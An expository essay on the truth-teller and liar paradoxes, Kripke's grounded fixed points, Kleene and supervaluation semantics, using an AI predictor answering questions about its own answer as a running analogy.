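# The truth-teller sentence as a model of an AI predicting its own answer

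## The truth-teller, the liar and a question about one's own answer

The truth-teller is the sentence "This sentence is true". Logicians study it alongside the liar, "This sentence is not true". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), the liar's discovery is often credited to Eubulides the Megarian, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. The liar leads to a contradiction whether one takes it to be true or not. The truth-teller can be taken as true or as false without contradiction, and no further fact seems to help decide between the two. Theories of truth differ on whether such a sentence has a truth value and, if so, where that value comes from.

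A forecaster can face a similar problem. Suppose an AI system must answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this question be yes?" Either answer would be correct, so a system built only to be accurate has no reason to prefer one. The logic of the truth-teller is therefore an obvious place to look for an account of what the answer depends on. The comparison may be imperfect, though, because a sentence can lack a truth value, while the system will give one of the two answers.

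### Trying each value in turn

The reasoning about both sentences relies on the T-schema, a rule associated with Alfred Tarski, which holds that a sentence is true exactly when what it says is so. For example, "Snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white. The rule is obvious for sentences like this one.

The liar leads to a contradiction under the T-schema. If it is true, then things are as it says, and it says that it is not true, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are as it says, so by the T-schema it is true.

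One could try to avoid the contradiction in "This sentence is false" by holding that the sentence is neither true nor false. This doesn't work for "This sentence is not true", because a sentence that is neither true nor false is not true, so the second half of the argument still applies. A theorist who holds that the liar has no truth value must therefore explain how "not" and "true" work for sentences without one.

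For the truth-teller, the same procedure leads to no contradiction. If we assume that the sentence is true, then what it says is so, and the T-schema returns "true". If we assume that it is not true, then what it says is not so, and the T-schema returns "not true". Each assumption is supported only by itself. The philosopher Saul Kripke (1975), in *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, remarked that such a sentence shares some of the liar's intuitive trouble because, although it is not paradoxical, it yields no determinate truth conditions. Jiang (2025), in *Truth and Dependence*, makes a related complaint. The truth-teller is about nothing but itself, so we should not need outside information to work out its truth value, yet the sentence alone is not enough.

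### Sentences as functions

Jiang expresses this trial and error mathematically, with 1 for true and 0 for not true. Each sentence has a function *f* that takes an assumed truth value for the sentence and returns the value that follows from the T-schema on that assumption. A fixed point of *f* is an input that *f* returns unchanged, so it is an assumed truth value that the reasoning leads back to.

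| Sentence | *f*(1) | *f*(0) | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Snow is white" | 1 | 1 | 1 only |
| "This sentence contains four words" | 0 | 0 | 0 only |
| The liar | 0 | 1 | none |
| The truth-teller | 1 | 0 | both 0 and 1 |

There are four functions from {0, 1} to {0, 1}, and the table has one example of each. The first two rows are constant functions, because the colour of snow and the number of words are the same whatever one assumes about the sentence. The liar swaps the two values, and the truth-teller leaves them unchanged.

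The second row, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that self-reference alone is not a problem. "This sentence contains four words" refers to itself, as the liar does, but it is simply false because it contains five.

When a function has two fixed points, Jiang compares the T-schema to a faulty definition in algebra. If someone introduces *x* as "the number whose square is 4", no number gets the name, because 2 and −2 both qualify. The condition is perfectly clear and both candidates meet it, and for that reason it fails to pick one out. (Jiang builds a full theory of truth on counting fixed points in this way, and it has rivals.)

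The method also works for several sentences at once, with a function that takes one assumed value for each. Jiang's example is a type of logic puzzle that Raymond Smullyan popularized. Every inhabitant of an island is either a knight, who says only true things, or a knave, who says only false things. A visitor meets two of them, A and B. A says that exactly one of the two is a knight, and B says that they are the same kind. There are four possibilities to try.

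| Assumption | A's statement | B's statement | So A and B would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both knights | false | true | knave, knight |
| Both knaves | false | true | knave, knight |
| A knave, B knight | true | false | knight, knave |
| A knight, B knave | true | false | knight, knave |

Only the last row has a result that matches its assumption, so A is a knight and B is a knave. The islanders talk only about themselves and each other, and the reasoning is circular, as it is for the truth-teller. But the other three assumptions fail, which gives the solver a reason to accept this one. Readers would complain that the puzzle was incomplete if two rows had survived, or that it contained a mistake if none had.

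The truth-teller's problem can also arise with more than one sentence. Kripke mentions two sentences, each of which says that the other is true. The function swaps the two assumed values, so it reverses a mixed assumption, which therefore fails, and leaves "both true" and "both false" unchanged. He also mentions an infinite list in which every sentence says that the next one is true. No sentence on the list refers to itself, even indirectly, yet one may still call them all true or all false.

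### Why the wording does not give such sentences away

Kripke argued that nobody can recognise these sentences by their form and set them aside. As part of his case, he defended self-reference. If we give the string of words "Jack is short" the name "Jack", it becomes a meaningful and true sentence about its own length. Kurt Gödel had also shown how to build self-referring sentences inside arithmetic, so anyone who rejects them all must reject a good deal of ordinary mathematics.

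Kripke's other argument is more important for what follows. He concludes that ordinary talk about truth always runs some risk of producing a liar or a truth-teller, and that no test of grammar or meaning will separate these cases from the harmless ones. Suppose that a man named Jones makes just one claim about the Watergate scandal, that most of Nixon's assertions about it are false. Normally we could check this by counting the true and false assertions. But suppose they are evenly split, apart from one more: "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." If Jones is right, this extra assertion is true, so most of Nixon's assertions are true and Jones is wrong. If Jones is wrong, the extra assertion is false, so most of them are false and Jones is right. Jones has unknowingly uttered a liar sentence because of what Nixon happened to say. Had he claimed instead that most of Nixon's assertions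 were *true*, the same facts would have made his claim a truth-teller.

### A question about one's own answer

The running example replaces the truth value with an answer. A predictor must answer yes or no to a question about the future, and its answer is correct if it matches what happens. The question is "Will your answer to this question be yes?" If the predictor answers yes, the correct answer was yes, and if it answers no, the correct answer was no. The question therefore defines a function from the answer given to the correct answer, and this function returns its input, as the truth-teller's does.

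Changing one word gives the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" A predictor that answers yes is wrong because its answer was not no, and one that answers no is wrong because its answer was no. As with the liar sentence, the correct answer is always the opposite of the one given. Other questions about one's own answer cause no such problem. The only correct answer to "Will your answer to this question have fewer than four letters?" is yes, because "yes" and "no" both have fewer than four letters.

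In *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever*, Rabern and Rabern (2008) use questions about a god's own answer to solve a puzzle by George Boolos. There are three gods, one of whom always speaks truly and one always falsely. In the version relevant here, the third chooses his words by tossing a coin. The Raberns propose asking a god whether he is about to answer with his language's word for no. The truthful god has no true answer and, being infallible, can only explode. They then ask the same question about the word for yes, which the lying god cannot answer because either word would make him tell the truth. A god who can answer both questions is the random one. The method depends only on whether a god can answer, so the Raberns never need to know which word the truthful god would choose if asked the "yes" question, which is what the predictor's case leaves open.

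Kripke repeats a story that provides a human example. Bertrand Russell once asked the philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell supposedly considered this the only falsehood Moore ever produced. Kripke points out that if everything else Moore said was true, his "no" was paradoxical rather than false, since the "no" itself was the only statement that could have made it true. A "yes" would have been a truth-teller, because with all his other statements true, "I always tell the truth" is true exactly if it is true. Russell's everyday question was about its own answer only because it covered everything Moore said, including that answer.

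### How an AI system comes to face such questions

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people can change what it predicts, so the forecaster often has to take its effects into account. Suppose users ask a widely used AI system whether a certain bank will fail this week. If "yes" would make depositors rush to withdraw their money and "no" would keep them calm, then either answer would come true once the system gave it. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after it has had its effects, and here both forecasts are.

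The bank is an impure case because the depositors' habits make each answer come true. If enough depositors ignored the system, one of the answers might stop being self-consistent. In the yes/no question, the answer alone determines whether it is correct. Nearly pure cases come up whenever a system has to predict its own behavior, such as whether it will refuse a certain request or what it will write next. They also come up for systems that resemble each other. If two copies of one program are each asked whether the other will answer yes, their answers work like Kripke's pair of sentences. Both are correct if both answer yes, and both are also correct if both answer no.

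A question can be about its own answer without containing the words "this question". Someone might ask a system, "Will the last answer in today's log be yes?" On most days, this is an ordinary forecast about someone else's query. But if it is the last query of the day, it is about its own answer, as in the running example, and the system may have no way of telling. This is Jones's predicament applied to forecasting, so a developer cannot eliminate such questions simply by filtering for self-referring phrases.

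### What an account should supply

Pointing out that both answers are consistent only describes the difficulty. An account also needs a verdict. For the truth-teller, the verdict might be that it is true, that it is false, that it has no truth value, or that it has one nobody can find out. For the predictor, it might be that one answer is right or that either is acceptable.

Eldridge-Smith's *Defusing a Paradox to a Hypodox* shows that it is easy to reach a verdict on the truth-teller without justifying it. He calls a matter a "hypodox" if the principles people accept leave it undecided but would allow a further principle to decide it either way. An everyday example is the twenty-first birthday of someone born on 29 February, which always falls in a year without that date. For the truth-teller, one further principle could hold that the sentence is false because nothing makes it true, and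 another that it is true because nothing makes it false. Whoever adopts one must justify it and show that the other is untenable or at least unjustified.

The answer for "Snow is white" depends on snow, the answer for the islanders depends on what A and B said, and the answer for Jones depends on the rest of Nixon's assertions. The answer for the truth-teller seems to depend on nothing. The predictor's answer must depend on something, because the predictor does answer, and two correct predictors may answer differently. The answer could come from a default in the program, a habit picked up in training, or a rule that somebody wrote for ties. Anyone who relies on the forecast needs to know which, because the source determines what would have to change for the answer to change.

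## Groundedness: how Kripke gives out truth values in stages

Kripke defined mathematically what separates "Snow is white" from the truth-teller. His procedure starts from facts that have nothing to do with truth, moves on to sentences about truth, and stops when it can decide no more of them. He calls the sentences it decides grounded.

Kripke imagines someone learning the word "true" from one rule: she may assert that a sentence is true exactly when she may assert the sentence itself, and likewise for denying. At first the rule doesn't help her with sentences that already contain "true", so she starts with other sentences. She knows that snow is white, so she may say that "Snow is white" is true. If she finds "Snow is white" printed in the New York *Daily News* of October 7, 1971, she may add that some sentence in that day's paper is true, and then that what she has just said is true. By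 continuing this way, she can decide most sentences about truth.

She never calls the truth-teller true or not true. To assert it is to say that it is true, and her rule allows that only if she may already assert it. To call it "not true", she would first need grounds for denying it, and she has none. Kripke intended this result when he chose the rule, so her silence does not mean that she judges the truth-teller false.

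### Two lists and the rules for gaps

To make this exact, Kripke represents the learner's grasp of "true" at any moment by two lists that do not overlap. One list, the extension, contains the sentences to which the word definitely applies. The other, the anti-extension, contains those to which it definitely does not, along with everything that is not a sentence. If a sentence is on neither list, the claim that it is true has no truth value yet. Kripke insists that this gap is not a third truth value, and compares it to a mathematical function being undefined for some numbers.

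He also needs rules for compound sentences whose parts may have gaps, and he mostly uses the "strong" rules of the logician Stephen Kleene. "Not P" has the opposite value to P, or a gap if P has one. The rule for "or" is as follows.

| P or Q | Q true | Q false | Q has no value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P true** | true | true | true |
| **P false** | true | false | no value |
| **P has no value** | true | no value | no value |

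"P and Q" is true if both parts are true, false if at least one part is false, and otherwise has no value. An "or" sentence is true if one part is true, even if the other has no value, so "Snow is white or the liar is true" is true. "Every" works like a long "and", and "some" works like a long "or".

The rules look only at the values of the parts, so they treat two gaps as if each could be filled independently, even when one part is the negation of the other. As a result, "The truth-teller is true or it is not" has no truth value when the truth-teller has none.

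### The jump from one stage to the next

Suppose we have an extension *E* and an anti-extension *A*. We can now evaluate every sentence of the language, reading "true" according to these lists. The sentences that come out true form a new extension, *E′*. Those that come out false form a new anti-extension, *A′*, together with the non-sentences. Logicians call this step the Kripke jump and write it as a function:

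Φ(*E*, *A*) = (*E′*, *A′*)

A fixed point is a pair of lists that the jump returns unchanged. In a fixed point, every sentence has the same value as the claim that it is true, or both have a gap. The function *f* took one assumed value, 0 or 1, for a single sentence. The jump applies the same test to a whole language at once, and it also accepts gaps as input.

The procedure begins at stage 0 with two empty lists, one for true sentences and one for false sentences. The lists at stage 1 contain the sentences that came out true or false at stage 0, and so on. Here is a small language with eight sentences, two of which, C and D, each say that the other is true.

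| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow is white | true | true | true |
| "Snow is white" is true | none | true | true |
| Snow is white or the truth-teller is true | true | true | true |
| The liar | none | none | none |
| The truth-teller | none | none | none |
| The truth-teller is true or it is not | none | none | none |
| C: "D is true" | none | none | none |
| D: "C is true" | none | none | none |

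At stage 0, the learner can evaluate "Snow is white" by looking at snow. "Snow is white or the truth-teller is true" is also true, because its first half is true. Every other sentence has no truth value at this stage, because it depends on the word "true", which she can't yet apply to anything.

The extension at stage 1 contains the two sentences that were true at stage 0, so "'Snow is white' is true" becomes true. The lists at stage 1 are not yet a fixed point, because this newly true sentence isn't in the extension. It enters at stage 2, after which nothing changes. (No sentence in the table is false. If we added "Snow is black", it would be false at stage 0 and would enter the anti-extension at stage 1, where "'Snow is black' is true" would become false.)

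The liar, the truth-teller, and the pair C and D have gaps at every stage. "The truth-teller is true or it is not" also has a gap at every stage, because both halves have gaps and Kleene's table then gives the whole sentence no value.

### Why the procedure never takes a value back

Kleene's rules are monotonic. If an "or" sentence is already true or false, replacing a gap among its inputs with either truth value does not change its value. The same holds for "not", "and", "some" and "every", so a sentence that has a value keeps it when the two lists grow.

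The lists never shrink from one stage to the next. The lists at stage 0 are empty, so the lists at stage 1 contain everything on them. By monotonicity, any sentence with a value at stage 0 has the same value at stage 1. The lists at stage 1 record the values at stage 0, and the lists at stage 2 record the values at stage 1, so the lists at stage 2 contain everything on the lists at stage 1. The same argument applies to every later stage.

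The procedure would fail if the learner treated "not yet in the extension" as "not true". The liar would then be true at stage 0, because the extension is empty. This would put it in the extension at stage 1, where it would be false, and it would be true again at stage 2. The procedure stays stable because she doesn't call a sentence untrue until she can deny it.

### Why it stops, and what it stops at

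The eight-sentence language runs out of new values quickly, but a richer one may not. Consider an infinite sequence that starts with "Snow is white", where each later sentence says that the one before it is true. Each sentence gets its value one stage after its predecessor, so no finite stage decides "Every sentence in the sequence is true". Kripke therefore adds a stage after all the finite ones, labeled ω, and gives it everything that is on the lists at any finite stage. Its extension contains the entire sequence, so the sentence about the sequence comes out true. The jumps then resume with ω + 1, and he combines the lists in the same way after every endless run of stages.

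The process must end. The jump adds at least one new entry at every stage that isn't a fixed point, and no entry is ever removed. The language may have infinitely many sentences, but the stages continue beyond any given infinity, so at some stage the jump adds nothing, and the lists there are a fixed point. For the language of arithmetic, Kripke identifies this stage as the first non-recursive ordinal, the first infinite position that no computer program can represent by an ordering of the whole numbers.

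The fixed point that this procedure reaches is also the least one. Let *F* be any fixed point. The empty lists at stage 0 contain nothing that *F* lacks. By monotonicity, a jump from the empty lists can't produce anything that a jump from *F* would not, and a jump from *F* gives *F* again. So stage 1 contains nothing that *F* lacks. The same reasoning applies to each later stage, and pooling the stages can't add anything that *F* lacks. All fixed points therefore agree on every value that the procedure gives out.

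*The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, a course handout from MIT, defines the same least fixed point without infinite stages. It gives twelve conditions that a set of sentences has to meet. For example, if the set contains a sentence, it must also contain the claim that the sentence is true, and if it contains two sentences, it must contain their conjunction. The set of all sentences, including contradictions, meets these conditions, so at least one such set exists. The extension of the least fixed point consists of the sentences that all such sets have in common. The truth-teller isn't among them, because the only condition that could require it applies only to sets that already contain it. This makes precise the idea that the truth-teller is supported only by itself.

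### Levels that depend on the facts

Kripke defines the level of a grounded sentence as the first stage at which it has a value. "Snow is white" has level 0 and "'Snow is white' is true" has level 1. The idea of levels came from Tarski, who avoided the liar by using a series of languages, each with its own truth predicate that applies only to sentences of the languages below it. But Tarski's levels are part of the sentence, so a speaker would have to choose one in advance. Kripke uses another Watergate example to show that this doesn't work for ordinary talk.

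Suppose Nixon's former counsel, John Dean, says, "Everything Nixon says about Watergate is false", and Nixon says, "Everything Dean says about Watergate is false." On Tarski's scheme, these claims can't both cover each other, because each would need a higher level than the other. Yet we can often tell who is right. Suppose Dean has made one other claim about Watergate, which is true, and all Nixon's other claims about Watergate are false. None of these other claims mentions truth. Nixon's sweeping claim is then false at stage 1, because Dean's true claim is a counterexample. By stage 2, everything Nixon said about Watergate is in the anti-extension, so Dean's sweeping claim is true at that stage.

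The two claims refer to each other, but both are grounded. If neither man had said anything else about Watergate, neither claim would have a truth value in the least fixed point, although one could consistently call either of them true and the other false. A circular sentence is therefore still grounded if a fact outside the circle determines its truth value.

### Starting from a guess

We can also start with lists that aren't empty. If we put the truth-teller in the extension before the first jump, it comes out true and stays true, because it takes whatever value we assume for it. If we instead accept its negation, by putting the truth-teller in the anti-extension, it comes out false and stays false. From either start, the procedure continues as before and ends in a fixed point.

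*The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth* states a general theorem that a starting guess grows into a fixed point if, when we first evaluate it, everything we put in the extension comes out true and every sentence we put in the anti-extension comes out false. The liar fails this condition in either set, because it comes out with the opposite of the value we gave it.

The pair C and D passes, as before, if we guess the same value for both. It fails if we put C alone in the extension, because C says that D is true and D is on neither list.

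| Starting guess | Truth-teller | "The truth-teller is true or it is not" | C and D | Liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | none | none | none |
| The truth-teller is true | true | true | none | none |
| The truth-teller is false | false | true | none | none |
| C and D are true | none | none | both true | none |
| C and D are false | none | none | both false | none |

The three sentences about snow are true in every row. One can also combine a guess about the truth-teller with a guess about the pair. The truth-teller and the pair each have three options, so the small language has nine fixed points.

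Kripke calls the truth-teller's value arbitrary because a fixed point that makes it false is as easy to construct as one that makes it true. He adds that we can extend any fixed point that leaves it without a value to one that makes it true or to one that makes it false. When the truth-teller has a value, that value came from the starting guess, and the rules only preserved it. Kripke thinks the least fixed point is probably the most natural model of our ordinary concept of truth, but he points out that the others never break the learner's rule.

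Stating the laws of truth as axioms doesn't remove the choice. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) cites a theorem by the logician Solomon Feferman that a set of sentences is a fixed point of the jump exactly when it satisfies the axioms of the theory KF (Kripke–Feferman). The axioms hold both in the least fixed point and in the ones that make the truth-teller true, so KF can prove neither the truth-teller nor its negation. Favouring the least fixed point requires adding something to the axioms.

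### Grounded, paradoxical, arbitrary and intrinsic sentences

Using all the fixed points, we can define four kinds of sentence exactly. One of the definitions uses intrinsic fixed points. A fixed point is intrinsic if no sentence that is true or false in it has the opposite value in another fixed point.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | has a truth value in the least fixed point | "Snow is white or the truth-teller is true" |
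| Paradoxical | has no truth value in any fixed point | the liar |
| Arbitrary | true in at least one fixed point and false in at least one other | the truth-teller |
| Intrinsic | has a truth value in at least one intrinsic fixed point | "I am true or not true" |

The only overlap among these kinds is that every grounded sentence is also intrinsic, because the least fixed point conflicts with no other fixed point. An arbitrary sentence is never intrinsic, because any fixed point that gives it a value conflicts with another that gives it the opposite value.

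The example in the last row is a variant of one in Kripke's paper, and Walsh (2024) calls it the tautology-teller in *Modal Definability in Kripke's Theory of Truth*. It has no truth value in the least fixed point, because neither "I am true" nor "I am not true" has one there. If we guess that it is true, its first half is true, which is consistent with the guess. If we guess that it is false, "I am not true" is true, which makes the whole sentence true and contradicts the guess. So it can be true but never false, and making it true commits us to no reasonably disputable claim about any other sentence.

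The statements of A and B, the two islanders in Smullyan's puzzle, are also ungrounded. Each depends on both, so Kleene's rules give neither a value if we start with no assumption about either. But only one assignment of truth values to the pair is consistent, so their values are intrinsic. Kripke's stages don't find these values because they never work by eliminating guesses.

Like the tautology-teller, the sentence "The truth-teller is true or it is not" is true in some fixed points and false in none, but it is not intrinsic. Under Kleene's rules an "or" sentence is true only if one of its halves is, so this one is true only in fixed points that give the truth-teller a truth value, though either value will do. Each of those fixed points conflicts with the ones that give the truth-teller the opposite value.

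Many people will feel that "The truth-teller is true or it is not true" should be true whatever value we choose for the truth-teller, since it has the form "P or not P". *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (2025) objects more generally that strong Kleene logic misses truths that hold merely because of logical relations between sentences. Even "Every true sentence is a true sentence" has no truth value in the least fixed point. The supervaluation version of the construction considers all ways of filling such gaps together, and it makes both sentences grounded and true.

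Kripke proves that there is a largest intrinsic fixed point, which contains every value that one can assign without an arbitrary choice. According to Visser's *Four Valued Semantics and the Liar* (1984), Zohar Manna and Adi Shamir independently discovered intrinsic fixed points in computer science. Unlike the least fixed point, the largest intrinsic one makes the tautology-teller true, and it is arguably the best model for someone who wants as many truth values as possible. But it still leaves the truth-teller without a truth value. Kripke does not firmly recommend one of these fixed points over the other.

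### What the list of possible values leaves out

Kripke explains some of these notions with words like "could" and "cannot". We *could* consistently give the truth-teller a value, he says, but the liar *cannot* have one. He has no such gloss for "intrinsic", and Walsh asks whether this is an accident. He sets up a formal language in which "necessarily" (□) means "in every fixed point" and "possibly" (◇) means "in some fixed point". With T(*x*) for "*x* is true" and F(*x*) for "*x* is false", two of the definitions become short formulas:

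- *x* is grounded: □T(*x*) ∨ □F(*x*)
- *x* is paradoxical: ¬◇T(*x*) ∧ ¬◇F(*x*)

An arbitrary sentence is likewise one for which ◇T(*x*) ∧ ◇F(*x*) holds. Walsh proves that no formula of this language defines the intrinsic sentences. He calculates that the language has 1,024 formulas about a single sentence that are distinct under the principles governing fixed points.

One can see why by listing the values that a sentence takes across all fixed points. Only six patterns are possible:

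1. always true
2. always false
3. never either
4. true in some fixed points and without a value in the rest
5. false in some and without a value in the rest
6. true in some, false in some and without a value in others

A sentence can't be true in some fixed points and false in all the rest, because a sentence that is true in one and false in another has no value in the least fixed point. A formula about a single sentence can pick out some of these patterns, but it can't distinguish two sentences with the same pattern. The tautology-teller and "The truth-teller is true or it is not" are both true in some fixed points and without a value in the rest, but only the tautology-teller is intrinsic. Telling them apart requires looking at what else has to be true or false in the fixed points where each is true. So even a full record of the values a sentence could have may not show whether giving it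 a value depends on an arbitrary choice about a different sentence.

Walsh also notes that there are infinitely many independent truth-tellers. For any finite selection from a suitable infinite collection, and any way of labelling the selected sentences true, false or neither, some fixed point matches the labels exactly. *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth* shows how to build such a collection in arithmetic, using a formula with a blank for a number. Filling in the blank produces a sentence that says of itself that it is true. Filling it in with 1, 2 and 3 gives three truth-tellers, and each of the 27 ways of labelling them has a matching fixed point. For example, there is a fixed point in which the first is true, the second is false and the third has no value.

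These sentences differ only in a number, but deciding the truth value of one doesn't settle the next. (C and D, however, must agree, because each refers to the other.) A policy such as "treat every truth-teller as false" may be sensible, but it would be a further principle of the kind Eldridge-Smith describes and would not follow from the fixed points.

### Visser's complaint

In the least fixed point, neither the liar nor the truth-teller has a truth value, so that model doesn't distinguish them. A fixed point that makes the truth-teller true distinguishes it from the liar, but not from "Snow is white". Castaldo (2021), in *Fixed-point models for paradoxical predicates*, credits Visser with the objection that no single one of Kripke's models can distinguish paradoxical sentences, truth-tellers, and plain truths and falsehoods. Ordinary speakers can, once they have thought about the examples,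 so the least fixed point seems to lack something that a model of our concept of truth should have.

The reply is that the truth-teller has a truth value in some fixed points, while the liar has none in any. Kripke says he needs the fixed points beyond the least one to define "paradoxical", and his definition refers to all of them. Comparing fixed points answers the charge that his theory can't tell the two sentences apart, but it won't satisfy someone who wants a single model to do so.

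Visser's own paper is more a case for four-valued logic than an attack. The four values are true, false, both and neither, and he presents models in which the liar is both true and false and the truth-teller is neither. On this four-valued picture, the liar must be both true and false, while the truth-teller need not be either. He contrasts this with Kripke's picture, on which the liar cannot be true or false but the truth-teller can be either.

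Castaldo thinks this may have unacceptable consequences. Some sentences would be both true and not true, and truth would no longer have to rest on facts about something other than truth. His tables for four-valued logic give an example. If the liar is both true and false and the truth-teller is neither, then "The liar is true or the truth-teller is true" is true because its first half is at least true, and it is not false because that would require both halves to be false. So it is simply true, like "Snow is white", although no fact about the world supports it.

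The four-valued remedy also does less than it first appears to, because, as Castaldo observes, its least fixed point is the same as Kripke's. A procedure that starts from empty lists therefore still leaves the liar and the truth-teller with the same gap. Some four-valued models do separate the two sentences, but logicians selected those models for that reason. Castaldo instead gives the truth predicate a third list, for paradoxical sentences, and keeps the models consistent.

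Kripke left words like "grounded" and "paradoxical" out of the language he was modelling because he thought they belonged to philosophers reflecting on that language from outside. Rosenblatt and Gallovich (2022), in *Paradoxicality in Kripke's Theory of Truth*, disagree, because people can say things like "Not all statements are paradoxical" and mean to include that statement itself. They add a predicate for "paradoxical" whose application at one fixed point depends on what happens at all the fixed points that extend it. The liar can then be described as paradoxical within a single model. The new predicate still has gaps, since their preferred model doesn't settle whether the sentence "If I am true, then I am paradoxical" is paradoxical.

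## Supervaluation and revision: working from every candidate value

Kleene's rules leave "The truth-teller is true or it is not" without a truth value, although one half of it is true whichever value we give the truth-teller. Two later approaches also reason from each possible value. Both assign every sentence a value, true or not true, work out what follows, and repeat this for every possible assignment. Supervaluation keeps the results that all the assignments share. The revision theory of truth uses each result as a new assignment and repeats the process.

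### Names that refer to nothing

Van Fraassen (1966) introduced supervaluation in *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic* for sentences like "Pegasus has a white hind leg". He found no plausible reason to call this sentence true or false, since Pegasus does not exist. But he denied that such gaps require an unusual logic. The argument "Mortimer is a man; if Mortimer is a man, then Mortimer is mortal; so Mortimer is mortal" is valid even if Mortimer does not exist, because validity only requires that the conclusion would be true if the premises were.

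Logicians had suggested giving the troublesome sentences arbitrary truth values. Van Fraassen proposed doing this in every possible way and seeing which sentences always get the same value. A classical valuation gives each simple sentence a truth value. If all the names in the sentence refer to something, the facts determine the value, and otherwise either value is allowed. The ordinary rules for "not", "or" and "if" then fix the values of compound sentences. In the supervaluation, a sentence is true if every classical valuation makes it true, false if every one makes it false, and otherwise has no value.

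Here is a version of his example, in which everything that exists is mortal, Mortimer exists and Pegasus doesn't.

| Sentence | Valuation 1 | Valuation 2 | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortimer is mortal | true | true | true |
| Pegasus is mortal | true | false | none |
| Pegasus is mortal or he is not | true | true | true |
| If everything is mortal, Pegasus is mortal | true | false | none |

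The third sentence is true although neither half has a truth value. As the last row shows, van Fraassen no longer lets us infer something about Pegasus from a claim about everything unless we add that Pegasus exists.

### Completing the truth predicate

Van Fraassen's *Presupposition, implication, and self-reference* (1968) applied his ideas about truth-value gaps to the liar. Kripke later offered supervaluation as an alternative to Kleene's rules in his construction, where it is unsettled which sentences the word "true" applies to.

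Suppose an extension and an anti-extension leave some sentences out of both. A completion assigns each remaining sentence to one or the other, so we can evaluate the whole language by classical logic. A sentence is true at this stage if it is true under every admissible completion, and false if it is false under every one.

This rule is monotonic, but for a different reason than Kleene's rules. Extending the lists rules out some completions, and whatever held in all the old completions still holds in those that remain. So the procedure can again start from empty lists and reach a least fixed point.

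At stage 0, the truth-teller is in the extension in some completions, which makes it true, and in the anti-extension in others, which makes it false. Its value varies, so it is placed in neither, and the same thing happens at every later stage. But "The truth-teller is true or it is not" is true in every completion, and so is the tautology-teller, "I am true or not true". Both are therefore true at stage 0, although the tautology-teller had no value in the least fixed point under Kleene's rules.

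The same goes for every theorem of classical logic. Kripke adds that the general claim "Every theorem of classical logic is true" is itself true in the new least fixed point. Under Kleene's rules, we could say only that the theorems are true whenever they have a value.

The truth-teller's own value remains arbitrary, because a starting guess still decides it, as it does under Kleene's rules.

### Which completions to allow

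A completion can be quite unreasonable. For example, it could put both the truth-teller and its negation, "The truth-teller is not true", in the extension. Kripke considers three conditions of increasing strictness:

- **Any compatible completion:** the completion only has to keep the entries already on the two lists.
- **Consistent completions:** the extension must also never contain a sentence together with its negation.
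- **Maximal consistent completions:** the extension must be a logically consistent set to which no further sentence can be added without contradiction. Such a set contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation.

A completion can treat the truth-teller and its negation in four ways.

| What the extension contains | The truth-teller is true or it is not | The truth-teller and its negation are not both true | The truth-teller is true or its negation is true |
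|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | true | true | false |
| Only the truth-teller | true | true | true |
| Only the negation | true | true | true |
| Both | true | false | true |

The first condition allows all four rows, and only the first of the three sentences is true in all of them. The second condition removes the bottom row, which makes the second sentence true in every remaining row. The third condition also removes the top row, which makes the third sentence, "The truth-teller is true or its negation is true", true in both remaining rows. Every condition keeps the second row, where the truth-teller is true, and the third row, where it is false.

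"The truth-teller is not true" means only that the truth-teller is outside the extension of "true", while "its negation is true" means that the negation is in the extension. A completion may leave out the truth-teller without including its negation, unless it must meet the strictest condition.

The choice of condition also affects whether Smullyan's islander puzzle can be solved. A said that exactly one of the two was a knight, and B said that they were the same kind, so B's statement is equivalent to the negation of A's. A maximal consistent set contains exactly one of the two statements, which is what A claimed, so A's statement is true and B's is false. Under the looser conditions, a completion can contain both statements or neither, and the puzzle stays unsolved.

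A condition so strict that no completion met it would be useless, since every sentence would then be both true and false in all completions. *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* gives a property, compactness, that guarantees fixed points without this defect, and the usual conditions are all compact. But Kripke warns that a version of the liar due to the logician Harvey Friedman limits how strict a condition can be.

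Logicians have also written axioms for these theories. *Axiomatic theories of supervaluational truth* (2024) reports that Andrea Cantini's theory VF holds in every fixed point of the version with consistent completions. Some of those fixed points make the truth-teller true and others don't, so VF, like KF, proves neither the truth-teller nor its negation.

### A true "or" with no true half

Supervaluation has the drawback that an "or" sentence can be true when neither half is true. Normally, if "The keys are in the drawer or in the coat" is true, we expect one of its halves to be true.

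The oddity is worse under the strictest condition. "Every sentence or its negation is true" seems to say that every sentence has a truth value, and it is true in the least fixed point. But Kripke points out that no fixed point gives every sentence a truth value, because the liar never has one.

Van Fraassen argues that the classical valuations go beyond the facts in every possible way, so anything they have in common correctly reflects the facts. On this view, "The truth-teller is true or it is not" is true because of its form, not because of either half. Similarly, someone who thinks that nothing yet settles how a coin tossed tomorrow will land can still accept that it will land heads or it won't.

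Fodor and Lepore claim in *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated* that supervaluation doesn't solve the problem, if there is one, of how a sentence without a truth value can mean anything, or of how classical logic can survive in a language with such sentences. It does seem strange to work out the truth of one sentence by giving another sentence values that it lacks. I expect the objection to have more force against the liar than against the truth-teller, because the T-schema overturns any value we assign to the liar, while the truth-teller could consistently be true or false.

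Supervaluation also has a less obvious drawback. Stern (2024), in *Adequate conditionals and Kripke's theory of truth*, distinguishes two properties of theories of truth. The first, which holds in every fixed point, is that a sentence is true exactly when the claim that it is true is true. The second, transparency, is that we can swap a sentence for the claim that it is true inside any longer sentence without changing the longer sentence's value. Some versions of Kripke's theory, including supervaluation, lack transparency. For example, "The liar is not true if and only if the liar is not true" is true in every completion. The liar is the sentence "The liar is not true", so transparency would let us replace the second half with "The liar is true". But the result, "The liar is not true if and only if the liar is true", is false in every completion.

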